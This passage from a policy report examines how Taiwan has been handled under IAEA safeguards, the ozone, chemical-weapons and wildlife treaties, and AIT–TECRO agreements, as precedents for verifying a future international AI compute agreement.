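The inspections do not depend on the answer. INFCIRC/133 predates the ROC's ratification, and INFCIRC/158 rests on American nuclear cooperation.

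### Non-governmental relations and wider inspections

The IAEA calls its relations with the authorities in Taiwan non-governmental and applies the safeguards agreements on that understanding. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force and adds a footnote that reads "And Taiwan, China". The next footnote states that the report's terms do not express any opinion on the legal status of a country, a territory or its authorities.

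In practice, the IAEA's "non-governmental" relationship with Taiwan is with a government regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission. The commission says it has kept an expert at Taipei's representative office in Austria since 1995 to work with the IAEA, and that it held a joint seminar on safeguards with the agency in 2025. The "non-governmental" label lets the IAEA deal with officials in Taiwan without treating their employer as the government of a state.

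This way of working continued when inspectors gained much broader powers. The traditional agreements concentrated on nuclear material that governments had declared, so they were poorly suited to finding secret sites. In 1997 the Board approved a model protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. States usually adopt it by signing a formal agreement, but Taiwan's regulator accepted the same measures in 1998 by exchanging letters with the IAEA. The regulator says it did so much earlier than most member states, and that inspections now include both routine and unannounced visits.

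Taipei had its own reasons to accept stronger IAEA measures. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*, the Institute for Science and International Security's summary of research by David Albright and Corey Gay, presents Taiwan's acceptance as a way to be more transparent. The Federation of American Scientists also connects it with the dispute over Taiwan's sovereignty. A regulator that deals directly with the IAEA gains some international standing, even under a name it would not have chosen.

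With the wider powers, the IAEA can reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of a place's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It must find no sign that anyone has:

- diverted declared material;
- secretly produced or processed material at a declared site;
- kept undeclared material or carried out undeclared nuclear activities anywhere else.

IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) says that the agency draws the broader conclusion only for states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. Taiwan has neither under those names. INFCIRC/158 rests on an older set of rules, and the IAEA reports separately on the three states that still have agreements of that type. Yet the statement includes Taiwan, again in a footnote, with the 74 states that received the broader conclusion. The IAEA evidently considers Taiwan's collection of agreements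 and letters equivalent to the standard documents.

In its latest statement, covering 2025 and published in June 2026, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and Taiwan, according to Japan's nuclear regulator. Taiwan's regulator counted 2025 as the nineteenth year in a row in which the IAEA had listed Taiwan among the places using all their nuclear material peacefully. The broader conclusion can also reduce the burden of inspection, because it allows the IAEA to adjust how often and how intensively it checks declared sites. The IAEA was doing this in Taiwan by 2023.

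### The secret weapons work

Taiwan was a much harder case for safeguards before 1988. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which a government can separate from the spent fuel (called reprocessing) and use in a bomb. In 1967 Taiwan's Defence Ministry proposed acquiring the means to produce plutonium for weapons. The physicist Wu Ta-you, President Chiang Kai-shek's science adviser, persuaded the president to reject the plan. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, some in the military later called Wu a traitor.

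Two years later Taipei arranged to buy the Canadian reactor, the same model that produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear test in 1974. According to a 1972 intelligence estimate in the American documents that Burr edited, the reactor could supply enough plutonium for two weapons a year. The analysts thought Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a device, but doubted that it would decide to build one. In 1974 the CIA concluded that Taipei was running its programme "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device in about five years, the Taipei Times reported.

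Taiwan needed a reprocessing plant to use the plutonium. In October 1973, the US government learned that Taiwan had approached Belgian and French companies about buying one. Taiwan's foreign minister told a visiting American team that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea. But in the summer of 1976, Rometsch inspected the reactor and nearby facilities at the Institute for Nuclear Energy Research (INER) and found signs of possible secret reprocessing work.

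The American embassy had also collected evidence. In September Washington told Taipei to rule out reprocessing, and Taipei promised that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". By January 1977 the State Department had learned that INER was in contact with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology.

The next discovery probably also came from an IAEA inspector. In March 1977 an official, whose name is blacked out in the released cable, told an American colleague in Tokyo about an unmonitored exit port in the pond that stored the reactor's used fuel. Fuel could have left through it without appearing in the IAEA's records. The inspectors had found no evidence that this had happened, and they blamed Taiwan's lack of cooperation rather than a flaw in the safeguards.

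Washington responded with a much longer list of demands. Taiwan had to stop work on reprocessing, uranium enrichment and heavy-water production, suspend operation of the research reactor and send its plutonium to the United States. It also had to consult Washington about other work that might be useful for a bomb. By May, Taipei had cancelled the reprocessing deal, closed a "hot laboratory" for highly radioactive material and shut down the reactor. Only a few INER officials knew the real reason for the reactor shutdown, and the others were told it was routine maintenance.

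Washington also required Taipei to place all its present and future nuclear activities under the US–ROC agreement. This helped close the main gap in INFCIRC/158, because coverage would no longer depend on where equipment came from. When West German firms wanted to sell to Taiwan's reactor projects in 1980, IAEA officials said their exports could go on the trilateral inventory. American officials replied that Washington and Taipei would both have to approve each addition and that the existing promises against weapons work would apply. The inventory therefore gave Washington some control over other countries' nuclear exports to Taiwan.

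The United States remained suspicious after the promises of 1977. In the summer of 1978 an American team found signs of a possible secret enrichment programme at the Chungshan Institute, which had close links to the military. Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president, complained that Washington was treating his government "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". A few days later he promised that his government had no intention of developing nuclear weapons. At about the same time, a State Department nuclear expert concluded that there was no evidence of a weapons development programme, although some of INER's research needed watching. The documents are strong evidence that Taiwan was preserving an option to build a bomb, but weaker evidence that its leaders had decided to build one.

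An informant exposed Taiwan's last known attempt to develop nuclear weapons. The CIA had recruited agents inside Taiwan's nuclear establishment, including Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director, who disappeared with his family in January 1988 while on holiday. Soon afterwards, American officials visiting INER found a hot cell, a shielded room where workers could separate plutonium by remote control but had not yet done so. Washington made Taiwan dismantle the hot cell and permanently shut down the research reactor, and had the new president, Lee Teng-hui, sign another promise not to work on nuclear weapons.

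IAEA inspectors gave valuable warnings in 1976 and probably in 1977, but their agreements dealt mainly with declared items, and it took an informant's departure and an American visit to expose the hot cell. In Burr's account, the closures followed American demands rather than decisions by the IAEA's Board. The episode is therefore good evidence for combining inspectors with intelligence and a government able to apply pressure, but weaker evidence that inspectors could have stopped the work alone. In 1998 inspectors gained powers to look beyond the sites Taiwan declares, which partly addresses the limits of the earlier agreements.

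### What made the arrangement work

Washington's control over nuclear supply was the most important condition. Taiwan needed American fuel and export licences for its power stations, and under a 1978 US law, governments that violated safeguards risked losing American nuclear exports. Taiwan also depended on the United States for its defence. Burr adds that its authoritarian government could give up nuclear projects without worrying about public opinion. A Taiwanese president today would struggle to hide from a fab's employees that a production line had stopped at Washington's request and not for maintenance.

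The United States and its allies have comparable control over the machines and design software that TSMC needs, but they also need TSMC's chips. Closing a research reactor did little harm to the United States, whereas cutting off supplies to TSMC would soon hurt American technology companies. A threat to do so would be less credible in a compute agreement unless the parties had other sources of chips or had already agreed to produce fewer.

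Beijing's absence from the IAEA was almost as important. For twelve years after Taiwan lost its seat, the agency's staff could treat silence as consent because no Chinese governor was there to object. By the time Beijing joined in 1984, inspections in Taiwan were established practice. Under a compute agreement like the MIRI draft, Beijing would hold a veto before inspections began.

The IAEA widened its inspections in Taiwan fourteen years after Beijing joined the agency. Beijing can therefore tolerate international inspections in Taiwan, and even stronger ones, at least where they build on an older agreement and help keep nuclear weapons out of Taiwan. Beijing would have a similar interest in knowing what TSMC's fabs produced, but it might demand more access to the results than the IAEA gives it.

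Accepting inspections also gave Taipei access to American nuclear fuel and reactors, even though it had no vote on the IAEA's rules. The MIRI draft offers Taipei no trade benefit.

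## Taiwan under treaties that restrict trade with non-parties

Taipei accepted nuclear inspections partly because it needed American fuel. Some treaties put similar pressure on non-parties by requiring parties to limit trade with them. These limits are reasonable when a non-party could join but chooses not to, but they are harsh on Taiwan, which usually cannot join. This problem has arisen under treaties on ozone-depleting chemicals, chemical weapons and endangered wildlife, and governments treated Taiwan differently in each case.

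### The ozone treaty's ban and its exception

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Most of these chemicals went into refrigerators, foams and aerosols, but electronics makers also used CFC-113 and another controlled solvent, methyl chloroform, to clean circuit boards. Taiwan's export factories therefore had much to lose from a ban.

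The original Article 4, reproduced in UNEP's *Control of trade with non-Parties*, required each party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from "any State not party to this Protocol" within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The parties later also banned exports of the chemicals to those states and imports from them of listed products that contained the chemicals. In 1993 the parties considered restricting goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, including circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. That restriction could have hurt Taiwan much more, but the parties never imposed it.

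When the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote the bans into American law, it explained in *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) that closing the American market would discourage companies from moving production to countries outside the treaty. The drafters of a compute agreement would likewise worry about companies moving fabs to countries outside it. The number of parties rose from 91 to 126 between March and December 1993, which suggests that the bans helped persuade countries to join, although joining also gave poorer countries access to money from the treaty's fund.

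Under Article 4(8) of the Protocol, parties may still trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds it "in full compliance" with the control measures and it has submitted data to show this. In November 1992 the parties made such a finding for Colombia. They also provisionally exempted any other non-party that sent in its data by the end of March 1993, and fourteen did so.

This exception applies only to a "State not party", although it otherwise seems to suit Taiwan. To use it, Taiwan would have needed the parties to treat it as a state and then decide in its favour, with the PRC present.

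### How Taiwan escaped the ban by not being a state

British government files show that, at the November 1992 meeting in Copenhagen, British diplomats sounded out other delegations on two solutions to this problem. The parties could make a formal decision about Taiwan under their general power to take additional action, or they could reach an understanding on Article 4 outside the meeting. Taiwan then raised the matter in a public statement. According to the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), a letter to Britain's mission in Brussels, the statement ended any early prospect of persuading all the parties, including China.

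The parties did not formally need Beijing's agreement, because their rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. But in the Foreign Office minute *Montreal Protocol*, Hogwood (1993) thought a vote unlikely. British environment officials regarded China's participation as "the jewel in the crown" of the treaty, and nobody wanted to risk a Chinese withdrawal. A majority-vote clause in a compute agreement may be of little use for the same reason.

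The Department of Trade and Industry's *Montreal Protocol* (1993) set out two possible readings of Article 4. On the first, the trade ban did not apply to Taiwan, because Taiwan was not a state and so could not be a "State not party". On the second, the ban applied to anyone who had not joined. The United States and Japan had already adopted the first reading, and Britain decided to follow them.

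A third possibility was that Beijing's membership covered Taiwan. A Foreign Office letter suggested that China would take responsibility for the island in its ratification. In the Hong Kong Government's *Hong Kong and the Montreal Protocol* (1991), a puzzled official replied by asking whether the Foreign Office's lawyers agreed. If Beijing's membership had covered Taiwan, the island's trade would have been lawful, but Beijing would have been responsible for factories it could not inspect or close.

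In *Montreal Protocol* (1993), Jill Barrett, a Foreign Office lawyer, called the reading Britain chose legitimate but "rather literal", and a poor fit with the treaty's environmental aims. She also warned that under the alternative, the parties might be left with "an unliftable ban" if they could not agree on how to exempt Taiwan. Britain had commercial motives too, since Hong Kong traded CFCs with Taiwan and British companies owned production plants there.

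European law was an obstacle because the English text of the existing regulation referred to trade with "non-parties", without the word "State". The European Commission took the view that this included Taiwan, which would bar European companies from selling the restricted goods there. Britain asked the Commission to copy the Protocol's wording, and by June 1993 the Commission's draft of a new regulation said "any State not party" in most of the trade articles.

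The literal reading kept trade open but gave up the leverage that the ban was meant to provide. When asked what it would do if Taiwan stopped complying, the EPA could promise only to review its options and "strongly encourage" compliance. British officials considered telling Taipei informally that their reading depended on its good behaviour, but they recognised that they could not publish such a condition and would struggle to enforce it.

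### Taiwan's compliance with the ozone treaty

Taiwan complied anyway, introducing controls on the chemicals in 1993 and sending data to the treaty's secretariat. Importers later needed permits and quotas, and the WTO's *Chinese Taipei #5967 (v.1)* (2020) records an import prohibition that Taipei justified on health and environmental grounds. According to Taiwan Today (2025), Taiwan issued rules in February 2025 on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which the parties had added to the treaty in 2016. Chipmakers use some HFCs to etch silicon, so these rules affect the fabs directly.

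"Voluntarily" fairly describes this record, though Taiwan's exporters had a strong interest in avoiding a ban that foreign governments could have revived by changing their interpretation.

The European Union eventually found a better solution than the literal reading. Article 14 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 2037/2000* (2000) applied the trade bans to territories not covered by the Protocol as if they were non-party states, but let the European Commission lift the bans for a territory whose authorities complied fully and submitted the data that parties submit. The Commission did this for Taiwan in its *Commission Decision of 6 March 2006* (2006), which uses Taiwan's WTO name, states that it is not a party, finds it "in full compliance" and exempts it from the restrictions.

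The parties to the Protocol didn't have to vote on that decision, so Beijing could not block it. The decision also avoided the question of whether Taiwan was a state. It preserved some leverage, because the Commission could refuse or withdraw the exemption.

Verification of Taiwan's status was weak by the standards of arms control. The Protocol has no inspectorate, and that status rested on Taiwan's own figures and on foreign governments' assessment of them. This was tolerable for chemicals that many countries produced and traded, because customs records provided some check. Officials could not rely on self-reporting alone for AI chips if a few thousand missing ones might matter.

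The wording still matters. The WTO's *Hong Kong, China #5098 (v.8)* (2026), notified in October, describes a ban on trading ozone-depleting chemicals and HFCs with "non-parties", the term that caused the trouble in Brussels. The notification does not make clear whether Hong Kong treats Taiwan as a non-party.

As a WTO member, Taiwan can now also appeal to trade law. In 1993, Ian Fletcher of Britain's trade department argued that after Taiwan joined the world trading system, governments could still restrict trade with a non-complying Taiwan for environmental reasons if they treated others in the same position equally. By the same logic, they would find it hard to justify a ban on a Taiwan that complied. Under a compute agreement, however, governments would probably invoke the WTO's national-security exception, which leaves them much more discretion.

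### Chemical weapons and the missing exception

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention has 193 parties. An OPCW background text, reproduced in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), lists only Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan as states outside the convention, and does not mention Taiwan as either a party or a non-party.

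The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules and restricts their transfer to states not party:

- Schedule 1 covers warfare agents such as sarin and their closest ingredients. Parties may transfer them only to other parties.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use. Since April 2000 parties have been allowed to trade them only with each other.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities. Parties may export them to non-parties if the importing government certifies that the use is peaceful.

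American export rules treat Taiwan as a non-party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. eCFR's *Chemical Weapons Convention Requirements* (1999), in the edition current in August 2026, lists every party by name and treats any other destination as a non-party. Taiwan is not listed. A note to the entry for China says that, for the convention's purposes, China includes Macau, but does not mention Taiwan. The United States therefore does not consider Taiwan covered by China's membership.

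A companion rule, eCFR's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC or Convention)*, is even more explicit. It requires a licence to export certain chemical technology to "all States not Party" except Israel and Taiwan, an exception that is needed only if Taiwan is in that category. In 1993 the EPA had concluded that Taiwan was not a "State not party" to the Montreal Protocol, so two American agencies have read almost the same phrase in opposite ways. The difference probably reflects the purpose of each rule more than any change in Washington's view of Taiwan, since export officials wanted a list of destinations that left no gaps.

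Because of the classification, the United States bars exports of Schedule 1 chemicals to Taiwanese companies and generally refuses licences for Schedule 2 chemicals. Schedule 3 chemicals are easier to obtain, including phosphorus oxychloride, which chipmakers have used to add phosphorus to silicon. The Taiwanese buyer gets an end-use certificate from its government, which states the quantity, the purpose and the user's address and includes a promise not to pass the chemical on. The American exporter sends a copy to the US Commerce Department within seven days of shipment.

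The American rules name three Taiwanese bodies that may issue these certificates, including the administration of the science park in Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters. The United States therefore accepts a Taiwanese agency's written assurance about the use of a sensitive chemical, even though it does not recognise Taiwan's government. A compute agreement could use similar certificates for shipments of chipmaking equipment and memory.

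Taipei says that it abides by the convention, but even a fully compliant Taiwanese chemical plant would remain cut off from Schedule 2 imports. The OPCW inspects plants in its member states, so it doesn't check Taiwan's declarations, and the convention has no equivalent of the ozone treaty's exception for non-parties that comply. A compute agreement should avoid this precedent, because AI chips and lithography machines are far more important to Taiwan's economy than Schedule 2 chemicals. The MIRI draft's limits on transfers are closer to the chemical convention's than to the ozone treaty's.

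### The wildlife sanctions of 1994

CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, works through permits. Parties may trade with non-party states that issue comparable documents, so Taiwan could remain outside the convention and still export legally, but trouble arose over enforcement.

In the early 1990s, shops in Taiwan were selling rhinoceros horn and tiger parts for traditional medicine, even though CITES banned international commercial trade in both. Taiwan outlawed domestic sales of rhino horn in 1992, but conservation groups found that the trade continued and petitioned the US government to act. In September 1993, US interior secretary Bruce Babbitt certified under the Pelly Amendment that Taiwan and the PRC were undermining CITES. The amendment lets the president restrict imports from countries that weaken conservation agreements.

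The CITES Standing Committee, which supervises the convention between full conferences, also judged the PRC's and Taiwan's measures inadequate. In March 1994 it urged parties to consider stricter measures against both, including bans on wildlife trade. Only the PRC could answer the criticism as a member, because Taiwan was not a party to CITES.

On 11 April President Clinton announced a ban on wildlife products from Taiwan, the first trade sanctions under the Pelly Amendment. He did not impose one on the PRC. The ban took effect in August and covered products such as reptile-leather shoes, coral jewellery and tropical fish. These were worth a little over $20 million a year, about a thousandth of Taiwan's exports to the United States. The embarrassment probably hurt Taipei more than the lost sales.

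Taiwan responded in October 1994 by amending its wildlife law and raising the penalties for illegal trade, and it also strengthened enforcement. Clinton lifted the ban on 30 June 1995, a little over ten months after it began.

Taiwan's compliance was only partly voluntary. It passed a ban on its own but enforced it seriously only under pressure, much as it had to be pressed into controlling its tuna fleet. CITES bodies and American officials both assessed its progress, but only the United States decided when to end the sanctions. Improved enforcement did restore normal trade, but the contrast with the PRC suggests that when two governments have the same failing, a non-party may be easier to sanction.

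### A clause for a compute agreement

A drafter could conclude from these cases that trade rights should depend on verified compliance rather than membership. The clause might restrict trade with any state or separate customs territory outside the agreement, unless inspectors find that it applies the same controls, in which case it would trade on the same terms as a party.

The restriction has to include the words "separate customs territory", or it would not cover Taiwan and the other governments would lose their leverage, as they did in 1993. The exception has to include them too, or Taiwan could not be exempted from the ban.

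The clause must also say who decides. If the finding required consensus, Beijing could veto it, and even majority voting did not help in Copenhagen. The inspectors' report could instead take effect automatically unless the parties agreed to reject it. As a fallback, each party could make its own finding from the inspectors' data, as the European Commission did from Taiwan's data. The Dutch government could then allow ASML to ship a machine to TSMC without waiting for Beijing. Using shared data would matter because governments with commercial interests in Taiwan might otherwise be too lenient, as Britain's conduct in 1993 gives some reason to expect.

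One objection is that equal treatment for outsiders removes the incentive to join. A government could comply from outside, keep its trade and avoid paying for the inspectorate. The drafters could address this by charging outsiders for their inspections, or by limiting the exception to territories that the agreement bars from joining.

Finally, the agreement should specify what happens if compliance lapses. The EPA had no answer to this in 1993, and in 1994 Taiwan had to satisfy the US president alone. A compute agreement could give Taipei notice of the breach, a deadline for correcting it and a list of the steps that would restore trade.

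## AIT–TECRO agreements between Washington and Taipei

The United States has not recognised Taiwan's government since 1979, but Hsieh estimates that the two have made about 370 agreements since then. Two nominally private offices sign them: the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) for Washington, and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) for Taipei. The agreements cover subjects from income tax and air safety to nuclear fuel. Washington could use the same channel to get detailed promises from Taipei for a compute agreement, and Beijing would have no vote on them.

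### How the channel works

AIT is a non-profit corporation under the laws of the District of Columbia. Its employees do not count as US government staff, but American officials can leave government service to work there and return later with their rights intact. The Taiwan Relations Act, which became law in April 1979, makes AIT the government's route for dealing with Taiwan. Three of its sections, as they appear in the United States Code's *Taiwan Relations* (2024), govern how an agreement comes about:

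1. Under section 6, when American law allows an agency to make an agreement concerning Taiwan, AIT enters into it, performs it and enforces it, as the president directs.
2. Under section 10, the United States accepts Taiwan's promises from a body that the president finds has authority under Taiwan's own laws to give them. An executive order of 1996 names TECRO.
3. Under section 12, the secretary of state sends the text to Congress. If the president thinks that publication would harm national security, only the two foreign affairs committees receive it, under an order of secrecy.

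Section 12 also requires an agreement made through AIT to get any review or approval it would have needed if a government agency had made it directly, so a president cannot use AIT's private status to avoid Congress. AIT and TECRO signed a trade agreement in 2023. Congress passed a law to implement it, and Hsieh concludes that President Trump cannot abandon the agreement.

Under Section 4 of the US *Taiwan Relations Act*, requirements in American law for recognition or diplomatic relations do not apply to Taiwan. The section also keeps in force the treaties that Washington made with the ROC before 1979, including a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation from the 1940s.

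Taiwan's constitution gives the legislature the power to approve treaties, and the government also submits major AIT–TECRO agreements to it. Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) notes that the latest trade agreement cannot take effect without the legislature's approval. Opposition parties hold a majority there, so a Taiwanese president who promised to limit chip production would need some of their votes.

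### Binding force and implied recognition

AIT and TECRO are technically non-governmental organisations, and some scholars have asked whether their agreements can bind the governments behind them. Hsieh replies that no government that has made such agreements with Taiwan has challenged their binding effect. More precisely, he says, these governments treat the agreements "as if they were binding".

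International law leaves room for a binding AIT–TECRO agreement. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as an agreement between states, but recognises that other subjects of international law can also make binding agreements. The International Court of Justice has held that even the minutes of a meeting can be a treaty if they create obligations. Enforcement is harder because only states can bring cases before that court. An AIT–TECRO agreement therefore needs its own dispute procedure.

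Signing a treaty can imply recognition. Hsieh recounts that in 1929 a US federal appeals court had to decide whether Chiang Kai-shek's ROC government in Nanjing could claim on an insurance policy signed by its rival in Beijing. The court held that the United States had implicitly recognised Chiang's government, partly by signing a treaty with it.

The Taiwan Relations Act makes the same conclusion difficult to draw today. Implied recognition requires an unequivocal intention to recognize, and American law now expresses the opposite intention. The act refers to "the governing authorities on Taiwan", and the 1996 order describes relations "without official representation or diplomatic relations".

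The offices have become less separate from the governments, though. Since 2023 AIT and TECRO have named the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) and Taiwan's Office of Trade Negotiations as "designated representatives" to carry out their trade agreements. Hsieh argues that this allows direct talks between the governments. After the 2023 agreement, Beijing warned Washington against agreements with Taiwan that had sovereign implications or an official nature. A compute agreement could use the same arrangement to let the US Commerce Department deal with Taiwan's economics ministry, but Beijing would raise the same objection.

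Without recognition, Taiwan's officials also lack an automatic right to immunity abroad, so Washington and Taipei negotiate it. The American Institute in Taiwan's list, *AIT-TECRO Agreements*, includes a 2013 agreement on privileges, exemptions and immunities. Chip inspectors would need similar protection, particularly if they carried records or samples out of Taiwan.

### Nuclear cooperation and other precedents for inspection

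The nuclear cooperation agreement is the closest precedent for inspecting fabs through this channel. AIT and TECRO's predecessor signed one in 1984, and a new agreement replaced it in 2014. Under the new agreement, Taipei gave up uranium enrichment and reprocessing, which Washington had spent much of the 1970s trying to stop, and in return it can buy American nuclear fuel and equipment.

The IAEA conducts inspections under the trilateral arrangement, which lasts only as long as Washington and Taipei have a nuclear cooperation agreement. The AIT–TECRO agreement therefore both permits nuclear trade and keeps the inspection arrangement in force. A compute agreement could use a similar structure, in which AIT and TECRO agree on the supply of chipmaking tools and a separate text gives the inspectors their powers.

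The channel has also covered material from other countries. AIT's list includes agreements on safeguards for nuclear materials from Canada in 1991 and France in 1993. A similar annex could cover Dutch lithography machines or South Korean memory, although the Dutch and South Korean governments would probably want some say in how Taiwan carried it out.

Several customs agreements are also relevant. A 2004 declaration concerns the stationing of personnel under the Container Security Initiative, an American programme that places US customs officers in foreign ports to select risky cargo for checks before it sails. A 2006 memorandum deals with smuggled nuclear and radioactive material. The 2023 trade agreement provides for confidential information exchanges and "compliance visits" in customs matters. Officials who can trace mislabelled shipments have some of the powers needed to trace a missing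 batch of chips, but none of these agreements was designed to check what a fab produces.

### The trade agreement of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 the two sides signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Washington. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, and Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, attended. USTR's *Ambassador Greer Oversees Signing of U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) describes it as an agreement that the United States and Taiwan made through AIT and TECRO, but in the agreement's text the parties are the two offices themselves.

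The drafters called Taiwan's government "the authorities of the territory represented by TECRO" and defined that territory by Taiwan's full WTO name, which includes the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu. The Taiwan Relations Act mentions only Taiwan and the Pescadores (Penghu). A compute agreement could use the drafters' definition, which is based on a name that Beijing accepted in the WTO.

Although it is a trade agreement, it has a long section on economic and national security. Under Article 5.2, Taiwan would have to:

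- align its export controls with American ones, particularly on semiconductors;
- adopt further rules to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching "covered nations";
- extend its controls to intangible technology, and to unlisted goods when national security requires it;
- set up administrative and criminal enforcement against smuggling and export violations.

An American defence procurement law defines the "covered nations" as China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Ching-Fu Lin, a law professor at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University, examines these clauses in an essay for The Diplomat, reposted by QOSHE as *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal*. He finds no precedent for them in American trade agreements. He argues that they correct a weakness in earlier cooperation on chip controls, which depended too heavily on one company, TSMC, obeying American rules.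 Under the agreement, both governments would share responsibility for enforcement.

Much of this would help a compute agreement. Inspectors tracking chips need a Taiwanese agency that can investigate a diverted shipment and prosecute those responsible. But the clauses are meant to keep technology from China, which would be a leading member of the kind of compute agreement MIRI proposes.

The two could conflict directly. Article 5.2 also bars Taiwan from science and technology cooperation arrangements with the authorities of "countries of concern", especially in fields such as AI. Taiwanese engineers might breach that clause by helping Chinese inspectors develop a test for identifying AI chips. Two other articles let Washington end the trade agreement if Taiwan makes a digital trade agreement, or a new bilateral free-trade or preferential economic agreement, with a covered nation. Washington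 could waive all these restrictions, but a compute agreement should state that it has done so.

Taiwan would have little protection in a dispute. If either side thinks the other has broken the agreement, it may take action under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". The agreement has no binding arbitration like that in the trilateral nuclear agreement, and it leaves Washington free to impose new tariffs for security reasons. Washington says only that it "may" consider Taiwan's cooperation when administering its export controls. Taiwan would therefore accept firm duties in exchange for benefits the United States could largely withdraw.

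### A signed agreement that is not yet in force

Eight days after the signing, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals*. The ruling undercut one of Taiwan's main gains from the agreement, a reduction in its rate under those tariffs from 20% to 15% (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should prepare response to possible U.S. Section 301 probe*). An opposition legislator asked whether the agreement was still in effect and complained that "everything is very chaotic" (Focus Taiwan's *KMT lawmakers urge clarity on U.S. tariff agreement ahead of Premier's report* (2026)). In early March, Taiwan's government was still waiting for Washington to clarify the agreement's status.

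Washington has since been rebuilding the tariffs under Section 301 of its Trade Act, which permits duties against unfair foreign practices. On 25 November it proposed a total rate of 15% for Taiwan, matching the February terms. 東森美洲電視's *美對台301關稅待定案！* (2026) ("US Section 301 tariff on Taiwan awaits a final decision") reports that the public can comment until 5 January 2027 and hearings begin on 25 January. It also quotes Cheng as saying both sides had agreed to keep the existing deal.

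Cheng said on 26 November that Taiwan's government will not send the agreement to the legislature until that process confirms the rate (謝, 2026, *美車何時進口零關稅？* ["When will American cars enter tariff-free?"]). The government will submit an investment memorandum with it. The legislature would then have to approve the agreement, which would enter into force the day after the second side gives written notice. As of December 2026, therefore, both governments still support the agreement, but its export-control clauses do not yet bind Taiwan.

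A dispute over tariffs, not chips, has caused the delay. If the same document had included a duty to admit inspectors, that duty would also still be on hold, so a compute commitment would be safer in a separate agreement.

### What Washington can impose without Taipei's consent

The United States already controls some of TSMC's sales without any agreement with Taipei. The US Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 Washington used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese technology company Huawei. TSMC complied because it could not make advanced chips without American tools.

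The rule works whatever Taiwan's legal status is, because it applies to companies and goods. Washington can also change it quickly, without a vote in Taipei or Beijing. But American officials still need permission from Taipei or the company to enter a fab in Taiwan, question its workers or install cameras.

The rule also depends on a company knowing who its customer really is. TSMC made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, and those chips later turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Other diversions happen after the chips leave the fab. Soon after the February signing, according to Ching-Fu Lin, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China through South-East Asia. One of the three worked in the company's Taiwan office. Taiwanese police and customs officers are better placed than TSMC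 to investigate such a case.

A compute agreement would probably need both American rules, which could deter TSMC from selling to an unapproved buyer, and Taiwanese law, which could punish smugglers and give inspectors access. Other governments could not rely on the American rules alone, because Washington can relax them whenever it wants to sell more chips.

### Pax Silica and Taiwan's missing signature

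Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to build AI supply chains among trusted partners and reduce their dependence on China. Governments join by signing a declaration. At the initiative's second summit, in Washington in June 2026, the United States announced nine new signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union. Taiwan took part as a "non-signatory participant", represented by a deputy minister of digital affairs, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). Taiwan's formal link to the initiative is a January 2026 joint statement with the United States.

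Taiwan's absence from the list is most likely due to diplomacy rather than any lack of importance, since it makes most of the chips that the initiative is meant to protect. A bilateral statement raises the question of Taiwan's status only for Washington, which has decades of practice in answering it. If Taiwan signed the common declaration, every other signatory would have to explain to Beijing why it had signed alongside Taiwan.

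If that explanation is right, even the members of Pax Silica prefer to have Taiwan sign a separate document, although most of them are friendly to Taipei and Beijing is not a member. A compute agreement that includes Beijing would then probably not have Taiwan sign the main text.

Taiwan's participation still has practical value. PaxPass, a platform launched at the June summit, will combine cargo verification, AI-based risk assessment and faster customs clearance for trusted shipments. The United States has committed $50 million to it. The platform could later help inspectors track AI chips from Taiwan to declared data centres, but members would first have to agree to share its records with an inspectorate, and perhaps with China.

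### The dependence on one government

Taiwan makes its commitments through AIT only to the United States, so Japan and the Netherlands would have no legal right to complain if Taiwan broke a promise about chip production. Beijing would have only an American assurance that Taiwan's fabs were respecting a cap, and it would have good reason to doubt that assurance because American companies design most of the AI chips made there.

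Taiwan would also depend on Washington's goodwill. Either side can end the new trade agreement on six months' notice once it is in force, and the president has wide control under the Taiwan Relations Act over how the government uses AIT. In compute negotiations with Beijing that excluded Taipei, a president could concede terms that mattered to Taiwan.

A 2020 law offers some protection by making it US policy to seek Taiwan's membership in international organisations that do not require statehood. This would include a compute body if its entry clause did not require members to be states. But other governments would not have to agree, and a later Congress could change the policy.

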